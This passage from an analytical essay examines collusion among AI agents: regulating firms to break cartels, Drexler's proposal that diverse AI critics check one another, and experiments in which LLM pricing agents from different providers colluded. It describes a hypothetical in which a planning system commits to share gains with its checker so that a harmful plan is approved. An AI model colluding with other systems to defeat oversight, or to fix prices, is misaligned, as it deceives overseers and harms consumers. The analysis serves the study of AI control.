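| Firms that must play best responses | Price | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.050 |
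| One | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| Two | 0.233 | 0.023 |
| Three | 0.200 | 0.020 |

If all five firms competed, each would earn 0.028. If one firm is regulated, the other four still gain by cutting output. If two are regulated, the other three would be better off if everyone competed, and making a smaller cut wouldn't change that, so regulating two of the five firms removes the reason for the rest to collude. When the largest firms are much bigger than the others, regulating them should have a greater effect, because they can expand output more.

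The same rule would be less effective in a market where firms set prices, because outsiders there usually raise their prices when colluders do. In the market with three shops, a regulator who forced only C to play best responses would lower A's and B's price from the full cartel's 1 to 0.783, still above the competitive 0.667. To reach the competitive price, the regulator would have to force two of the three shops to play best responses, leaving the third with no one to collude with.

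Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that regulators could focus on major firms. Their result is a good reason to try this where firms compete by choosing quantities, but a much weaker one for pricing software.

### Does variety prevent collusion?

Some researchers hope to prevent collusion by deploying a variety of AI systems. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), the engineer K. Eric Drexler disputes the assumption that several highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude and act as one. He proposes using many systems with different knowledge, abilities and roles, such as some that make plans and others that look for faults in them. A deception should be harder to sustain when it requires more systems and those systems differ more, since a single critic can expose it.

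The benefit of having many reviewers depends on how independently they decide. Suppose each reviewer would approve a faulty plan with probability 0.8, and a single objection stops the plan. The table shows the chance that the plan passes.

| Reviewers | They decide independently | They all decide alike half the time | They always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% | 80% |
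| 10 | 11% | 45% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 41% | 80% |

Twenty copies that always decide alike are no better at catching a faulty plan than one reviewer. Even if the copies decide alike only half the time, adding more of them never brings the chance that a faulty plan passes below 40 percent. Five independent reviewers are enough to bring it below that level.

Larger groups also split the gain from colluding among more members. Suppose colluding reviewers split a gain of 5 equally, and a reviewer that reports the others gets a reward of 1. Two reviewers would get 2.5 each by staying silent, but ten would get only 0.5 each, so each of the ten would rather report. The incentive to report disappears if the reviewers all want the same result, because each then values the whole gain rather than just its share.

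Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had argued the opposite in *AGI Ruin*, published earlier in 2022. He argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, even if their goals differ. For instance, the system that designs a plan could commit to sharing the gains with the system that checks it. If the checker could verify that commitment, it would have a reason to approve a harmful plan.

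DupocBot already does something similar in simple games by looking for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but such proofs may be impossible to find for large neural networks. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems more capable than people, so experiments with current models can't confirm or refute it.

Experiments can, however, test whether using models from different providers is enough to prevent collusion today. In the two-firm markets without rules, the three mixed pairs averaged a grade of 3.22 and the three identical pairs averaged 2.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mixed pair with the highest grade, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.74 above the average for the same two models when each was paired with itself. A rough calculation suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, but it is the largest of three comparisons.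 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reasonably conclude that they have no evidence mixing providers reliably disrupts collusion.

In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee, small amounts of variety did not reliably reduce collusion, whether the variety was a difference in model size or a mixture of two models. Lee's market with all four models fits Drexler's argument better, but it is a single mixture and most of its runs had not settled.

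These models coordinated without reading each other's code. They had similar instructions and incentives, and each could see what its rival had done. Those conditions may be enough for two systems from different providers to collude. The reply to Drexler is therefore stronger in practice than it might seem from a dispute about superintelligence, at least when systems differ only in who made them.

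Drexler means more kinds of variety than different providers. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, differences in the sellers' patience and information weakened collusion much more than the difference in model size did. This suggests that an owner who wants independent systems should vary the systems' information and goals as well as their providers.

Using a variety of systems protects less against collusion in a market than on a panel of critics where any member can stop a plan. In a market, shops A and B can profit from a high price even if C refuses to join them. On the panel, colluders need every member's approval, so one honest critic is enough to stop them.
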